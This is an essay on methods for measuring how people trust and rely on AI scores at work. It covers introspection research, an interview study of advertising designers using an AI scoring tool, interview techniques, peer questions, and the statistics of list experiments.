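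This shows less about each person than its fame suggests. If position had no effect, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. The percentages imply that the actual numbers were 6, 9, 16 and 21, which could have happened if position swayed only 11 of the 52 people. Many of those who denied its influence may therefore have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had not planned to study position, but noticed its effect after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. A larger study with nightgowns found a similar effect, but Nakajima and colleagues report that later researchers have found a preference for the right, a preference for the middle, or no preference.

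*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, objects that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper who compares the stockings and picks the last pair because it feels softest may describe that process accurately without knowing that the pair's position made it feel softer. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it does not help researchers who study reliance, because they want to know the cause. A designer may sincerely describe judging a layout by its colours and balance, and still not know that she would have judged it differently without the score.

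Another of Nisbett and Wilson's examples is closer to working with an AI score. Sixty students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one particular person had behaved. This information had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others, but the students reported using it moderately in every case. If people describe their use of AI scores in the same way, someone who says "I take it into account to some extent" could be following the score closely or ignoring it.

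More recent experiments suggest that people know more about how they make choices than Nisbett and Wilson believed. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports studies in which 723 Americans each made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed in nine attributes, such as the size of the home. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with each person's report. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

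The researchers also showed these choices to 421 other people and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers did worse than the people who had made the choices. The two groups should have done about equally well if people explained their own decisions only by reasoning as an outsider would. However, the conditions favoured accurate reports, because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. About half of those choosing homes also used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded.

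People are less accurate about influences they do not intend. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including anchoring. Participants' reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45. They had some awareness, but their reports accounted for at most about 20 per cent of the variation in influence.

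People may be only partly aware of how an AI score influences them. The score is a visible and plausible reason for a decision, like the size of a home, so a designer can probably say whether she gives it more weight than her client's instructions. But if she sees the score before she judges the design, it may also anchor her opinion, and she may not notice how far it has shifted her view.

This problem may be worse for indirect questions than for direct ones. A worker can answer "Do you trust it?" by reporting her current attitude, but to answer "How did the score affect your design?" she has to identify a cause, which Nisbett and Wilson thought people did badly. An interviewer can reduce the difficulty by asking what she changed after seeing the score. She may remember that correctly, but she would still have to guess whether she would have made the change anyway.

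### Whether asking changes behaviour

Answering questions about something can change what people later do, which psychologists call the "question-behaviour effect". A nurse who has just rated her trust in an alert might start checking it more carefully, or might follow it more often to be consistent with a favourable answer. If a study measured her trust before observing her decisions, those decisions would then partly reflect having been asked.

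Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether asking people about their trust in an AI changes how they use it. The 149 participants identified patterns in Kandinsky Figures (pictures made up of simple shapes) with help from an AI. Some rated their trust before the first block of tasks and others before the second. The researchers also varied the length of the trust scale. Neither the timing nor the length affected how often participants agreed with the AI or how quickly they worked. The researchers had told participants how reliable the AI was, and participants' use of its advice matched that figure.

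The result is reassuring, but with about 75 people on each side of a comparison, an experiment is likely to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation and could easily miss a smaller one. Telling people how reliable the system was may also have limited the questionnaire's effect on them. Employees often don't have that information, so a question about trust might have more effect at work.

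Other kinds of question may also be more disruptive than a trust scale, as asking for a first diagnosis seems to have been in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment. A designer who spends an hour explaining how she uses a score may think about it more than someone who ticks twelve boxes, and may use it differently the next day. Researchers who plan both to interview people and to record their decisions should therefore do the recording first.

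### Ranking the reasons

The tendency to give answers that suit the questioner has the strongest evidence. Dell and colleagues could measure it because the two videos were identical, and they found a large effect. They studied strangers discussing a video player, though, so the size of the effect among employees is unknown.

Differences in what people mean by trust come second. Ventura and colleagues studied AI advice, so their evidence is more relevant than the Bangalore interviews, but their accuracy bonus and the lack of risk to participants probably increased the overlap between ratings. Limited self-knowledge comes third. A long history of experiments supports it, but recent ones suggest that people's reports are often partly right and sometimes very accurate.

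The risk that asking creates an opinion ranks fourth. People do reject some statements about trust when they can, but this has little effect on overall scores. Translation ranks fifth because the concern is reasonable but has little direct evidence. The concern that asking changes behaviour ranks last because Schrills and colleagues looked for this effect and did not find it.

Avoiding the word "trust" therefore works well for only one of the three best-supported reasons for doing so, the differences in what the word means. It helps somewhat with workers who want to please the interviewer, but not with those who fear their employer or do not know how much a score has influenced them. Researchers worried about honesty may gain more by being independent of the employer and keeping answers confidential than by rewording the questions.

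## How an indirect interview works

Ogawa and colleagues wanted to know how far advertising designers trusted and relied on an AI score. They chose to ask indirectly, through questions about what the designers did with the score and how they felt about it, and then looked for trust and reliance in the answers.

### The job and the score

The designers work for a Japanese company that makes images and videos for online advertisements. Since 2020 they have used AdScoreAI (a pseudonym), an AI system from their employer's parent company. A designer uploads an image or video, and the system returns a number that predicts how well it would perform as an advertisement, by measures such as how often people click. The parent company trains the model on the results of past advertisements, about 100,000 of them by 2024.

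The designer sees this number beside the score of a benchmark, the project's best-performing current advertisement. The basic rule is that a new design must score higher than the benchmark. Designers call this a win, and after a loss they have to revise the design and try again. They also upload several versions as they work and prefer the one with the highest score, so the AI affects many small choices as well as the finished advertisement. They typically complete about nine designs a day, and in principle no other designer reviews the work before it goes to the sales department.

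Under this rule, a record of submitted designs would show almost perfect compliance with the score, whatever the designers thought of it. Designers still judge for themselves whether a design looks good enough, and they can stop at a narrow win or try for a higher one. They also know the system far better than participants in most experiments know theirs. The shortest-serving designer in the study had two years' service and, at nine designs a day, would have finished about 4,000.

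### The questions

Ogawa and colleagues studied the company before they interviewed its designers. They spoke several times to three managers, responsible for product, operations and engineering, and in July 2024 they visited the office and watched designers at work. They used the conversations to learn the company's rules and vocabulary, and to distinguish a designer's beliefs about the system from how it really worked. Without this preparation, an interviewer might not have known that a designer had to redo a design that "lost". The researchers did not analyse their conversations with the managers as data.

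The operations manager recruited 12 designers who differed in the media they worked on, their length of service, their earlier training and experience, and their gender. This method, called maximum variation sampling, makes a small sample more likely to include contrasting views, but it can't reliably show what proportion of the company's designers hold each view. Each designer gave one video interview in September or October 2024, lasting 71 minutes on average. The researchers had planned to recruit more people if new ideas were still emerging after the twelfth interview, but decided that none were.

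The interviewers had a guide but departed from it when a designer mentioned something interesting. They avoided asking directly about trust or reliance, as in "Do you trust AdScoreAI?", because they thought people mean different things by those words. Instead, they asked "How do you feel about the score?" and "How do you perceive it?", which invite a designer to describe an attitude. To invite her to describe behaviour, they asked how she used the score and made it part of her work. They also asked how her view of the system had changed over time.

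A designer who is asked "How do you feel about the score?" may talk about its accuracy, but she may also talk about stress, wasted time or the relief of having a decision made for her. This breadth is the main attraction of the question, but it also makes the answers harder to interpret. A designer who is annoyed by the score may still trust it, so the interviewer has to keep asking until it is clear whether she also distrusts it.

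The interviewers avoided opening with the words "trust" and "reliance", but the words often came up anyway. Sometimes the designer introduced them and sometimes the interviewer did, and the interviewers then asked more about them. The published quotations do not show who used them first.

The interviewers asked directly about benefits, challenges, conflicts and ways of coping. This is reasonable, since people probably agree more about what counts as a benefit than about what counts as trust. But a question about challenges invites complaints. Ten of the 12 designers were dissatisfied with the time they spent adjusting designs to get a winning score, and some of that agreement may be due to the question.

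### From transcripts to themes

An indirect interview doesn't produce a score, so researchers need another systematic way to draw conclusions about trust from what people say. Ogawa and colleagues used thematic analysis, a common method of sorting interview material into recurring ideas.

One researcher transcribed the recordings word for word, and two read the transcripts line by line. The lead researcher then marked the striking passages and gave them two sorts of label, or code. One summarised the passage in the speaker's own words, and the other named its topic. After every three interviews, the two researchers discussed and revised the labels. The whole team grouped related passages into themes and revised the themes until everyone agreed. Finally, they matched the themes to their research questions, one of which was how designers trust and rely on the AI and why.

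One of these labels appears in the published findings. A designer called the AI a "decluttering partner" because its scores helped the designer discard ideas that were hard to give up. Other designers had said that the score ended their indecision, or that they no longer needed to ask colleagues for an opinion. Ogawa and colleagues grouped all these remarks under the first designer's phrase, although nobody else had made the comparison.

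When a designer never mentions trust, the researchers have to infer it. One designer observed that basically all finished designs beat the benchmark's score, but not all of them go on to outperform the benchmark. On its own, this remark only describes how advertisements perform. Ogawa and colleagues placed it in a theme about uncertainty and trust, next to remarks by designers who said outright that they did not trust the score because it guaranteed nothing. Their reading is plausible, but it depends on those other remarks, because someone who expects predictions to fail occasionally could make the same observation and still trust the score a good deal.

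### What the designers described

Among the designers Ogawa and colleagues interviewed, P8 could not fully rely on the score "because there's no certainty", and P11 did not trust it because a high score might still lead to a poor result. Other designers also knew that the score could be wrong but minded less. P3 treated it as an indicator that promised some effectiveness, and P6 saw it as a sign of potential and thought the true effect would appear only when the advertisement ran. A questionnaire might have shown that P3 trusted the score more than P8 did. The interviews suggest that P3 trusted it more because P3 never expected certainty from it.

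In that remark, "rely" seems to mean something closer to trust. It can hardly refer to behaviour, since P8 had to beat the benchmark like everyone else. Ogawa and colleagues note that Japanese speakers often use the words for trust and reliance interchangeably, so the team had to choose between the English words by context when translating.

Some designers valued the score for its objectivity, a quality distinct from accuracy. "I trust the objectivity of AI," said P6, who thought that designers and sales staff have preconceptions about what is in fashion, while the score comes from a large amount of data. P6 gave the example of a woman in her twenties designing an advertisement for men in their sixties. P6 would rely on the AI in that case because the designer's own taste is a poor guide and she has no man of that age to ask. Jian and colleagues' twelve statements cover whether a system is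 reliable and has integrity, but not whether it makes up for the user's bias.

Trust also changed with experience. P1 trusted the AI more after borrowing elements from the benchmark design and seeing the score rise. In a project aimed at women, P5 saw a picture of the Earth exploding get a high score, and asked, "How on earth can I trust an AI that makes such evaluations?" P11's trust rose or fell with how advertisements performed after publication. P11 had the best evidence of the three, because those results showed whether the AI's predictions came true. P1 had learned only that the AI gives higher scores to designs that in some way resemble an advertisement that already works.

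P11 said "I don't trust the score itself" but, when discussing how to work with the AI, said "I trust the AI's output". The two remarks are compatible if P11 doubts that any single score guarantees success but still considers the scores a good guide for choosing between designs. On a scale from 1 to 7, P11 would have had to choose one number for both opinions.

Trust explained only some of the designers' reliance. P3 accepted any design that beat the benchmark because there was no time to do more. P9 first tried to beat it by as much as possible, but began to settle for any win after noticing that high scores did not always bring good results. Ogawa and colleagues interpret this as declining trust that weakened reliance, although P9 thought the rules might also be a big reason. P5 expressed complete distrust but still found the score useful when the sales team asked why an advertisement contained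 a particular image. P5 could reply that the advertisement had a winning score. A manager who heard only that reply might conclude that P5 trusted the system.

### Asking about one event

Questions such as "How do you use the score?" tend to get general answers, and people may describe their work as they think it should be done. Interviewers can reduce this risk by asking about something that happened. In *The critical incident technique* (1954), the psychologist John Flanagan described such a method for finding out what a job requires. The interviewer asks about a particular occasion that went noticeably well or badly, what led up to it, what the person did and how it turned out. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* recommends the method for learning how employees interpret their work settings.

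An interviewer at the advertising company could ask: "Think of a time when following the score led to a better advertisement. What happened, from the moment you saw the score?" The interviewer could then ask the same about a time when following it made the advertisement worse. An incident is useful for this technique only if the person can judge whether what they did helped or harmed the outcome. The designers often can, because they find out how their advertisements performed, but a loan officer who refuses an applicant usually can't.

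*Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* used the technique partly because questions about a specific event may reduce answers shaped by social expectations, and may discourage people from reciting a standard description of what they do. The study did not test whether the questions had these effects. In *I should have discharged him but I felt guilty*, a study of clinicians' emotions, the interviewer asked each clinician to choose a case and describe "the actions and decisions you took, and the events that followed". Such questions can bring out admissions like the one in the title, which few people would make if asked about their usual practice.

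P5's exploding Earth is an incident of this sort, although it came up in a less structured interview. An interviewer using Flanagan's technique would have asked what P5 did next. P5 might have submitted the picture, looked for another one that also won, or complained to a manager. Each would be a different form of reliance or resistance. The published account does not include P5's response, so the story is good evidence of distrust but not of behaviour.

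The technique's weakness is that it collects memorable events. A designer who completes nine advertisements a day will remember the absurd score and forget the hundreds that seemed about right. The incidents can therefore show how a score helps or misleads people, but not how often. Asking for one good and one bad incident also produces equal numbers of each, even if one kind is rare at work.

### Reconstructing a decision

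The critical decision method examines a single event in more detail. Psychologist Gary Klein writes in *Critical Decision Method*, on his website, that he developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as a variant of Flanagan's technique that adds follow-up questions, or probes, about the person's expertise, such as which cues mattered most.

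*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), a guide for management researchers, divides the interview into four sweeps through the same event. The table applies these sweeps to an invented case in which a designer preferred one version of an advertisement but submitted another.

| Sweep | What the interviewer does | Sample question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an incident | Asks for a difficult decision and lets her tell the whole story | "Can you tell me about an advertisement where you and the score preferred different versions?" |
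| Checking the timeline | Retells the story and asks her to correct it | "You changed the background after the second loss. Is that the right order?" |
| Deepening | Returns to each turning point and asks what she knew and considered | "What were you looking at when you gave up the first version?" |
| "What if?" | Asks how things might have gone under different conditions | "If you had been free to submit a losing design, which version would you have sent?" |

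The last question addresses the problem of mandated use. If the designer answers that she would have sent her own version, she followed the score because of the rule, not because it persuaded her. If she says she would have sent the other version anyway, the score may have changed her mind, or she may have doubted her own version from the start. The interviewer can go back to the timeline to see when those doubts began. A log of her uploads would look the same in all three cases.

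Her answer is still a guess about a situation that did not arise. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about self-knowledge apply to it, especially if the score had already affected her view of the two designs. The "what if?" question is therefore more likely to reveal a rule she resented than an influence she did not notice.

Brown and colleagues suggest many probes for the third sweep. One, "Were you following any standard rules or operating procedures?", separates judgment from obedience without mentioning the AI. Another, "How did you know to trust the information?", is less suitable here because it assumes that she trusted it. An interviewer could instead ask how she decided what to do with the information. Brown and colleagues also describe applied cognitive task analysis, a related technique in which interviewers ask experts about times when their own judgment differed from what the equipment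 indicated. Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance depend on such disagreements, so this question could help researchers connect interviews with experiments.

The method needs time and a knowledgeable interviewer. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, interviews with 31 people about indecision in emergency command took over 51 hours, or about 100 minutes each. Brown and colleagues advise interviewers to learn enough about the job to speak as near-experts, much as Ogawa and colleagues did with the managers' help. The method works best for unusual and difficult decisions, but much of a designer's day consists of small choices between similar layouts.

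Brown and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget details or later invent a better reason for a decision. The second sweep should catch some mistakes, because the designer hears her own story and can correct it. They also argue that the method is meant to show how a person handled a situation, not to establish exactly what happened. That is a fair defence when the aim is to learn how experts think. It is weaker when the aim is to study reliance, because the researcher needs to know whether the score changed the decision, and an invented reason would mislead them about that.

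### Watching a recent case

In contextual inquiry, the researcher sits with people while they work and then asks about what she has just seen, so she depends less on memory. *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators*, which sets out a study of technology for sharing eye examinations between opticians and hospitals, explains that people know their own working habits only tacitly because they are immersed in them every day, so a researcher should observe them and talk to them where they work. The study planned to combine this method with the critical incident technique, and to offer professionals two further short interviews about their readiness to adopt AI tools. Adding the critical incident technique makes sense because it covers exceptions to the ordinary work that the researcher observes.

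At the advertising company, the researcher could watch a designer make one advertisement, note every upload, and afterwards ask, "You changed the headline as soon as that score appeared. What were you thinking?" The designer doesn't have to remember whether the change came before or after the score, because they both saw it. She still has to explain why she made the change, but it happened only a few minutes ago. An advertisement from two weeks earlier would be harder to remember, because if she finishes nine designs a day, she would have made about 90 others since.

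If observation would disrupt the work, the researcher can ask the designer to walk through a finished case: "Could you open the last advertisement you submitted and show me the versions in the order you made them?" The designer can then rely partly on saved files and scores instead of memory. Asking for the last advertisement, instead of letting the designer choose, also makes a flattering or dramatic example less likely.

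A walkthrough can also introduce people to a system. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a moderated walkthrough at an online psychiatry clinic in southern Denmark. The clinic's psychologists assess people who refer themselves, and the model uses patients' questionnaires to predict the probability of each of four treatments, for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The moderator can ask clinicians what they make of a particular probability while they are looking at it. Because the clinicians are new to the system, their answers can show how trust might begin, whereas the advertising designers had years of results to draw on.

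People may behave differently when a researcher is watching them. A designer who normally accepts the first win might spend longer on the layout to look conscientious. Ogawa and colleagues watched designers at work to prepare for their interviews, but did not report what particular designers did with particular scores. Their findings about reliance therefore rest on what designers told them.

### Naming trust and leaving it undefined

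An interviewer can mention trust without defining it. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, did this in video interviews of about an hour with 20 users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users ranged from people who knew almost nothing about birds to professional ornithologists. The researchers asked them to describe their trust relationship with the app in their own terms.

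Most users thought the app was right nine or ten times out of ten, and said they trusted it. But many checked its answers before accepting them. They compared their photograph with reference pictures, considered whether the species was common in the area, or asked more experienced birdwatchers. One user recorded birds identified by the sound feature only after confirming them some other way. Others knew too little about birds to check. One of them called the app perfect as far as they knew, but admitted that they could not have spotted its mistakes.

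Kim and colleagues found this gap because they asked about both trust in general and particular identifications. They would have missed the checking if they had asked only whether people trusted the app, and they might have mistaken it for distrust without that general question. Together, the answers suggest that users can trust a system and still verify its output.

The interviewers studied trust without using the word in any of the questions listed in the paper's appendix. They asked users "How do you know if Merlin is correct or incorrect?" and what they lose when the app is wrong. They also described two imaginary situations with higher stakes. In one, a vet needs to identify a sick bird before treating it, and in the other, the user can win or lose money on a game show. Some people who always used the app on walks would not use it for the sick bird, because they thought an unwell or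 very young bird would be too hard for it to identify. An interviewer could adapt this for the designers by asking, "Would you go by the score if your own bonus depended on how the advertisement performed?"

Kim and colleagues based their analysis on an existing theory rather than on the users' own terms. After reading five transcripts, they chose a model that fitted them, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. They then considered whether the users were vulnerable at all. Eight of the 20 said that they lost nothing material when the app made a mistake, but many described disappointment or frustration, and some worried about spreading false reports of sightings. They concluded that "trust" was the right word. This is debatable, since disappointment is a small thing to risk, but few studies examine the question so openly.

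The bird app study and the advertising study are not a fair test of direct against indirect questions, because Merlin's users had chosen the app and could ignore any answer, while the designers had to produce a winning score. People find it easier to talk frankly about trust when nobody requires them to use the system. The comparison does suggest that an interviewer can use the word "trust" without spoiling the interview, provided that people can say what they mean by it and also describe particular cases.

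### Starting without a fixed definition

The sociologist Herbert Blumer gave the best-known argument for studying a concept such as trust without first defining it. His paper *What Is Wrong with Social Theory* (1954) distinguishes between definitive and sensitizing concepts. A definitive concept has clear criteria that let a researcher identify every instance of it. Sensitizing concepts "merely suggest directions along which to look". Blumer thought most of the concepts used to study social life, such as culture and personality, were sensitizing, and that this was not just because sociology was a young science.

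His reason was that the same process takes a different form in each setting. He gave the example of assimilation, which happens differently for a rabbi from Poland than for a peasant from Mexico. A researcher who looked only for a fixed set of signs could miss it in one of them. She has to study how each person's life has changed, then work out what the two cases have in common.

Trust in AI seems to vary in this way. In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 Swedish healthcare professionals and 12 patients about a system that questions patients in an automated chat and then reports their symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses. They asked the professionals about their responsibilities, the AI's role, and how it affected their decisions and their meetings with patients. One influence on trust was whether patients were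 able and willing to describe their symptoms accurately. The advertising designers didn't have this worry because they uploaded their own work. A list of signs of trust written for one workplace would probably have left out something important in the other.

A fixed definition can also suggest ideas to the people being interviewed. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* based its interviews on an existing theory of trust between people and computers, which led the interviewers to prompt clinicians to compare the system with expert clinicians. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians might not have made this comparison without the prompt. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that the comparison matters to them at work.

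Blumer also had a sharper objection to researchers who define a concept by the test that measures it. If intelligence is the score on an intelligence test, there is nothing more to say about it than the score. If the score stands for something wider, such as the ability to solve business problems or plan a campaign, the test has not made that wider ability any clearer. Anyone who defines trust as the average of Jian and colleagues' twelve ratings faces the same dilemma. Researchers usually reply by validating the scale, which means checking that it agrees with related measures and that its scores change when a system fails. Blumer would not have accepted correlations alone, because two measures can correlate without showing what either one measures. But a researcher who combines correlations with a stated definition of trust has a better reply than Blumer allowed.

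A sensitizing concept can be stretched to fit anything. If trust has no agreed boundary, an analyst can find it in every remark about a score, including a plain observation about how advertisements perform. Blumer thought the great vice of such concepts was that researchers take them for granted and use them as vague stereotypes, without checking whether they fit the case. His remedy was to look for features of a case that the concept does not cover, and then revise the concept.

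Ogawa and colleagues did some of this. They began with a notion of trust from earlier research, as a belief in what the AI can do, but kept it out of their opening questions. The designers' answers complicated that notion. P6 trusted the AI to be impartial as well as effective, and P5 did not accept that a design's effectiveness could be judged separately from its appearance. The researchers concluded that trust depends on the role designers expect the AI to play as well as on how accurate they expect it to be, a conclusion that a questionnaire about accuracy would not have led them to.

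Kim and colleagues nevertheless advise researchers to state a definition of trust. This is compatible with Blumer's argument if the definition appears in the analysis and not in the questions. The designers can then talk about the score in their own words, and readers can still see which remarks the researchers counted as trust, and why.

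## Indirect survey questions and what they add in error

An interviewer hears each person's answer and knows who gave it. Indirect survey questions can offer more protection. A peer question asks people about their colleagues or classmates instead of themselves. A list experiment asks people about themselves, but the researcher can't tell what any one person answered. Researchers have used both, mostly with students, to study AI use that people might not want to admit. Both formats add error, and for list experiments we can calculate the size of the random error.

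### Asking about other people

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 students at the University of Chicago about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 per cent said they used it themselves, but the figure for their peers was about 90 per cent. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas says the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the typical answer for their peers was four to five days.

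Every student is also one of the other students' peers. The two questions should therefore give the same figure for the whole group, as the University of Chicago explains in its account of the study. The gap suggests that at least one set of answers is wrong, but not which one, because it is the sum of two possible errors:

gap = (true share − share who admit it) + (share people guess − true share)

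Sixty per cent of the students said they use AI, and they guessed that 90 per cent of other students do. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels out the true share, so the gap can't be used to estimate it. If the true share is 90 per cent, the guesses were right and a third of users denied using AI. If it is 60 per cent, the students were honest about themselves but overestimated everyone else's use. If it is 75 per cent, a fifth of users denied using AI and the guesses were 15 points too high.

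The researchers described the gap to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. According to The Hechinger Report, some answered that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being "lazy" or "not able to complete coursework independently". One thought students feared expulsion. Another thought that only a small share of students relied on AI for coursework, and that this led others to assume most did. *Underreporting of AI Use* concludes that social desirability bias is a key driver of the gap. Imas puts the true figure at about 90 per cent, partly because he has seen ChatGPT open on laptops throughout his own classes. He acknowledges, however, that the researchers had no record of what students did.

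The students' explanations are weak evidence because they are opinions about why other people answered as they did. A student who overestimates how many classmates use AI will naturally think those who deny it are lying.

The wording may also have produced part of the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90 per cent as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas describes asking about "a representative friend". If 60 per cent of students use AI, a typical student uses it, and everybody could correctly say so. The direct question would then give 60 per cent and the indirect question 100 per cent, even if nobody lied or misjudged their classmates. Researchers can avoid this by asking how many students out of 100 use AI.

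*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at Middlebury College, asked students what share of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. Their average estimate was 65.2 per cent, while 61.6 per cent said they used it at least occasionally themselves. The paper treats the self-reports as accurate and concludes that students slightly overestimate their peers' use. Ling and colleagues found a gap in the same direction but attributed it mostly to people underreporting their own use. Neither survey can show whether the self-reports are accurate.

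Questions about peers work best when respondents know their peers well. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on social desirability bias, recommends defining the group precisely, for example as "your close friends". But even classmates who see each other daily may not know much about each other's AI use. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom hid their use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Guesses about peers will be too high if people notice those who use AI but overlook those who don't, and too low if most users hide their use. Trust is even harder to observe, because colleagues see only what a person does with an AI tool's score.

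Bursztyn and colleagues describe a variation that tests for dishonesty more directly. Researchers ask one group how many others would say they agree with a policy, and another group how many would truly agree. If the two estimates are similar, people do not expect much lying. The answers are still only beliefs about other people. But a general tendency to overestimate agreement should affect both estimates, so the difference between them is better evidence of concealment than either estimate alone.

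In some workplaces the gap could be reversed. Imas expects that employees under pressure to use AI would exaggerate their own use, and so report more for themselves than for their colleagues.

### Hiding an answer in a count

Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its loan officers have approved an application on the strength of an AI score, without reading the file. A researcher randomly divides 1,000 officers into two groups of 500. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have worked at more than one branch", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "I have approved an application without reading the file." If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, the difference of 0.3 should be due to the added statement, so the researcher estimates that 30 per cent of officers have done this. With any number of harmless statements,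 J, the rule is:

estimated share = average count for J + 1 statements − average count for J statements

An officer who answers "three" does not reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of the three, but answering "five" means agreeing with every statement, so researchers usually include a harmless one that few people will agree with. The estimate also assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the others, and that people count it if, and only if, it is true of them.

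The harmless statements protect the officers, but they also add random variation, because some officers have worked at several branches and others have not. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimate is

√(1²/500 + 1²/500) = 0.063

or 6.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 42 per cent. If the researcher instead asked all 1,000 officers directly and 30 per cent said yes, the standard error would be

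√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) = 0.014

or 1.4 points. The list experiment would need about 19,000 officers to be as precise.

A precise answer is of little use if people lie, so the researcher has to consider random error and bias together:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

If the list removes all bias, its total error is 6.3 points. A direct question has a total error of 5.2 points when its bias is 5 points, and 10.1 points when its bias is 10. The two methods have equal error when the direct question's bias is about 6.2 points, and above that the list is better. If 30 per cent of officers have approved an application without reading it, the list is better only if more than a fifth of those officers would deny it when asked directly.

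The break-even point depends on the sample size, so the table gives it for several sizes, with the same standard deviation and a true share of 30 per cent.

| People surveyed | Standard error, list (points) | Standard error, direct question (points) | Bias at which they are equal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| 4,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

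Few employers have thousands of people who work with the same AI score. If a bank with 400 loan officers surveyed all of them, the list would compare even less favourably with a direct question. The direct question would have no sampling error, but the list would still have error from randomly dividing the officers into groups.

### List experiments on AI use

The standard deviation of 1 is realistic. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with 924 Vietnamese undergraduates that had a standard error of 6.8 points. The harmless statements were about things like getting a top mark or planning to take a summer course, and the sensitive one was about using ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests. The average count was 1.821 in the first group, which saw only the harmless statements, and 2.058 in the group that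 also saw the sensitive one, which gives an estimate of 23.7 per cent. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6 per cent said they had cheated.

The 14-point difference is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 28 points. Estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. The list produced an estimate that about 33 per cent of female students in their later years had cheated, 43 points higher than the estimate for newer female students. This implies a rate of about −10 per cent among the newer students, which is impossible.

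Researchers can reduce the random error with a double list experiment, in which each person reports how many statements apply to them on each of two lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used one to estimate what share of workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, had ever used AI to help complete a study. They asked 504 workers directly and gave 1,996 the lists. The direct question gave an estimate of 11.3 per cent (confidence interval 8.7 to 14.3), and the lists gave 14.2 per cent (9.7 to 18.7). The difference could easily be due to chance. The interval from the lists was wider even though about four times as many people answered them. On these figures, researchers would need to give the lists to about ten people for each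 person asked directly to get an equally precise estimate.

Both estimates may be far too low. Sehgal and colleagues examined a separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. They matched these histories to records of the studies each person had completed and found that 68 per cent had used ChatGPT to help with at least one. About 63 per cent of the people surveyed also used ChatGPT weekly. If those people used it on studies at the same rate as the donors, then at least 43 per cent of everyone surveyed had done so, three times the list estimate.

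The donors were not a random sample, so that figure is only a rough guide, but fear of admitting AI use is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The donors had completed more than 1,700 studies each on average and had used ChatGPT in only 1 per cent of them. Someone could easily forget a single question put to a chatbot two years ago, or not think of it as help. A list experiment can encourage people to be honest about what they remember, but it can't reveal use they have forgotten or would describe differently. Igor Chirikov, writing for the University of California about his survey of over 95,000 students, made a point similar to Kapoor's. The survey asked indirectly about cheating with AI, but students still had to recognise that what they had done was against the rules.

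### Checking the formats against true answers

List experiments on sensitive subjects tend to produce higher figures than direct questions, and researchers often assume this is because people answer more honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that the higher figures could also come from false positives, where the list method attributes the behaviour to people who have not done it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need another source that shows whether each person has done it. Among people who have not, the lists with and without the sensitive item should give the same average count, so any difference must be an error.

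Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments in this way, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question. Markhof and colleagues asked Ugandan firms about tax evasion. The false positive rate was about 18 per cent with the list and 5 per cent with a direct question. The review defines this rate in two ways, so the 18 per cent could be a share of the honest firms or of the firms reported as evaders. However, when asked directly, 85 per cent of the firms that had evaded tax denied it. Kuhn and Vivyan asked people whether they had voted. Some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without properly considering the statements on the list.

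Careless answers bias the estimate from a list question. Suppose one person in ten ignores the statements and gives a number around half the length of the list. These people's answers would average 2 for four statements and 2.5 for five, so the fifth statement raises their average by 0.5. Because they make up a tenth of the sample, the estimated share of people who had approved a loan without reading the file would be 5 per cent even if nobody had done so.

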